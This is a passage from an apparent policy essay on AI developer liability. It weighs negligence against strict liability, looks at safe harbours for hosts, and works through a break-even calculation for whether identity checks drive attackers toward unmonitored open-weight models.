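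But logs also give developers a reason to avoid hosting. Ramakrishnan observes that a victim can trace misuse more easily through a hosted model than through published weights, so a developer worried about lawsuits may prefer to publish the weights, even though that is riskier. Under negligence, the developer would have to consider that a court might find that choice careless. Strict liability doesn't add this deterrent, because the developer owes the same whether or not it had a good reason to publish. Combining strict liability with heavy record-keeping duties for hosts could therefore encourage developers to publish weights, the kind of release that is hardest to control.

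A safe harbour instead rewards verified access with legal protection. The economists Schwartzstein and Shleifer argue that when an activity benefits society more than the company carrying it out, meeting a safety standard should sometimes replace liability and sometimes only reduce the penalty. The decision in *Riegel* took the first approach, and lawsuits over the protected devices fell. But the FDA had examined those devices closely before sale, so a host that has only filled in a form about its identity checks has a much weaker claim to the same protection.

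Strict rules for hosted models may also push attackers towards open-weight ones. Suppose a host catches 40 percent of malicious users before they do any damage, and a new identity rule drives away 400 of them. Without the rule, the host would have caught 160 and missed 240. The rule therefore increases the number of uncaught attackers if more than 240 of the 400 continue their attacks with open-weight models on private machines, where nobody would catch them, and reduces it if fewer do.

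The break-even share is one minus the host's detection rate, so here it is 60 percent. For a host that catches 90 percent of malicious users, it is 10 percent. A host with excellent monitoring therefore gains less by turning suspicious customers away, and is sometimes better off monitoring them instead.

This calculation treats the two kinds of model as equally dangerous. Open-weight models were still some months behind in hacking ability in late 2026, so an attacker who switched would usually lose some capability, and the rule could be worthwhile even above the break-even share. Honest users also switch. A security researcher who fails an identity check can keep working with a private model, but the host loses a customer who might have reported flaws in its safeguards.
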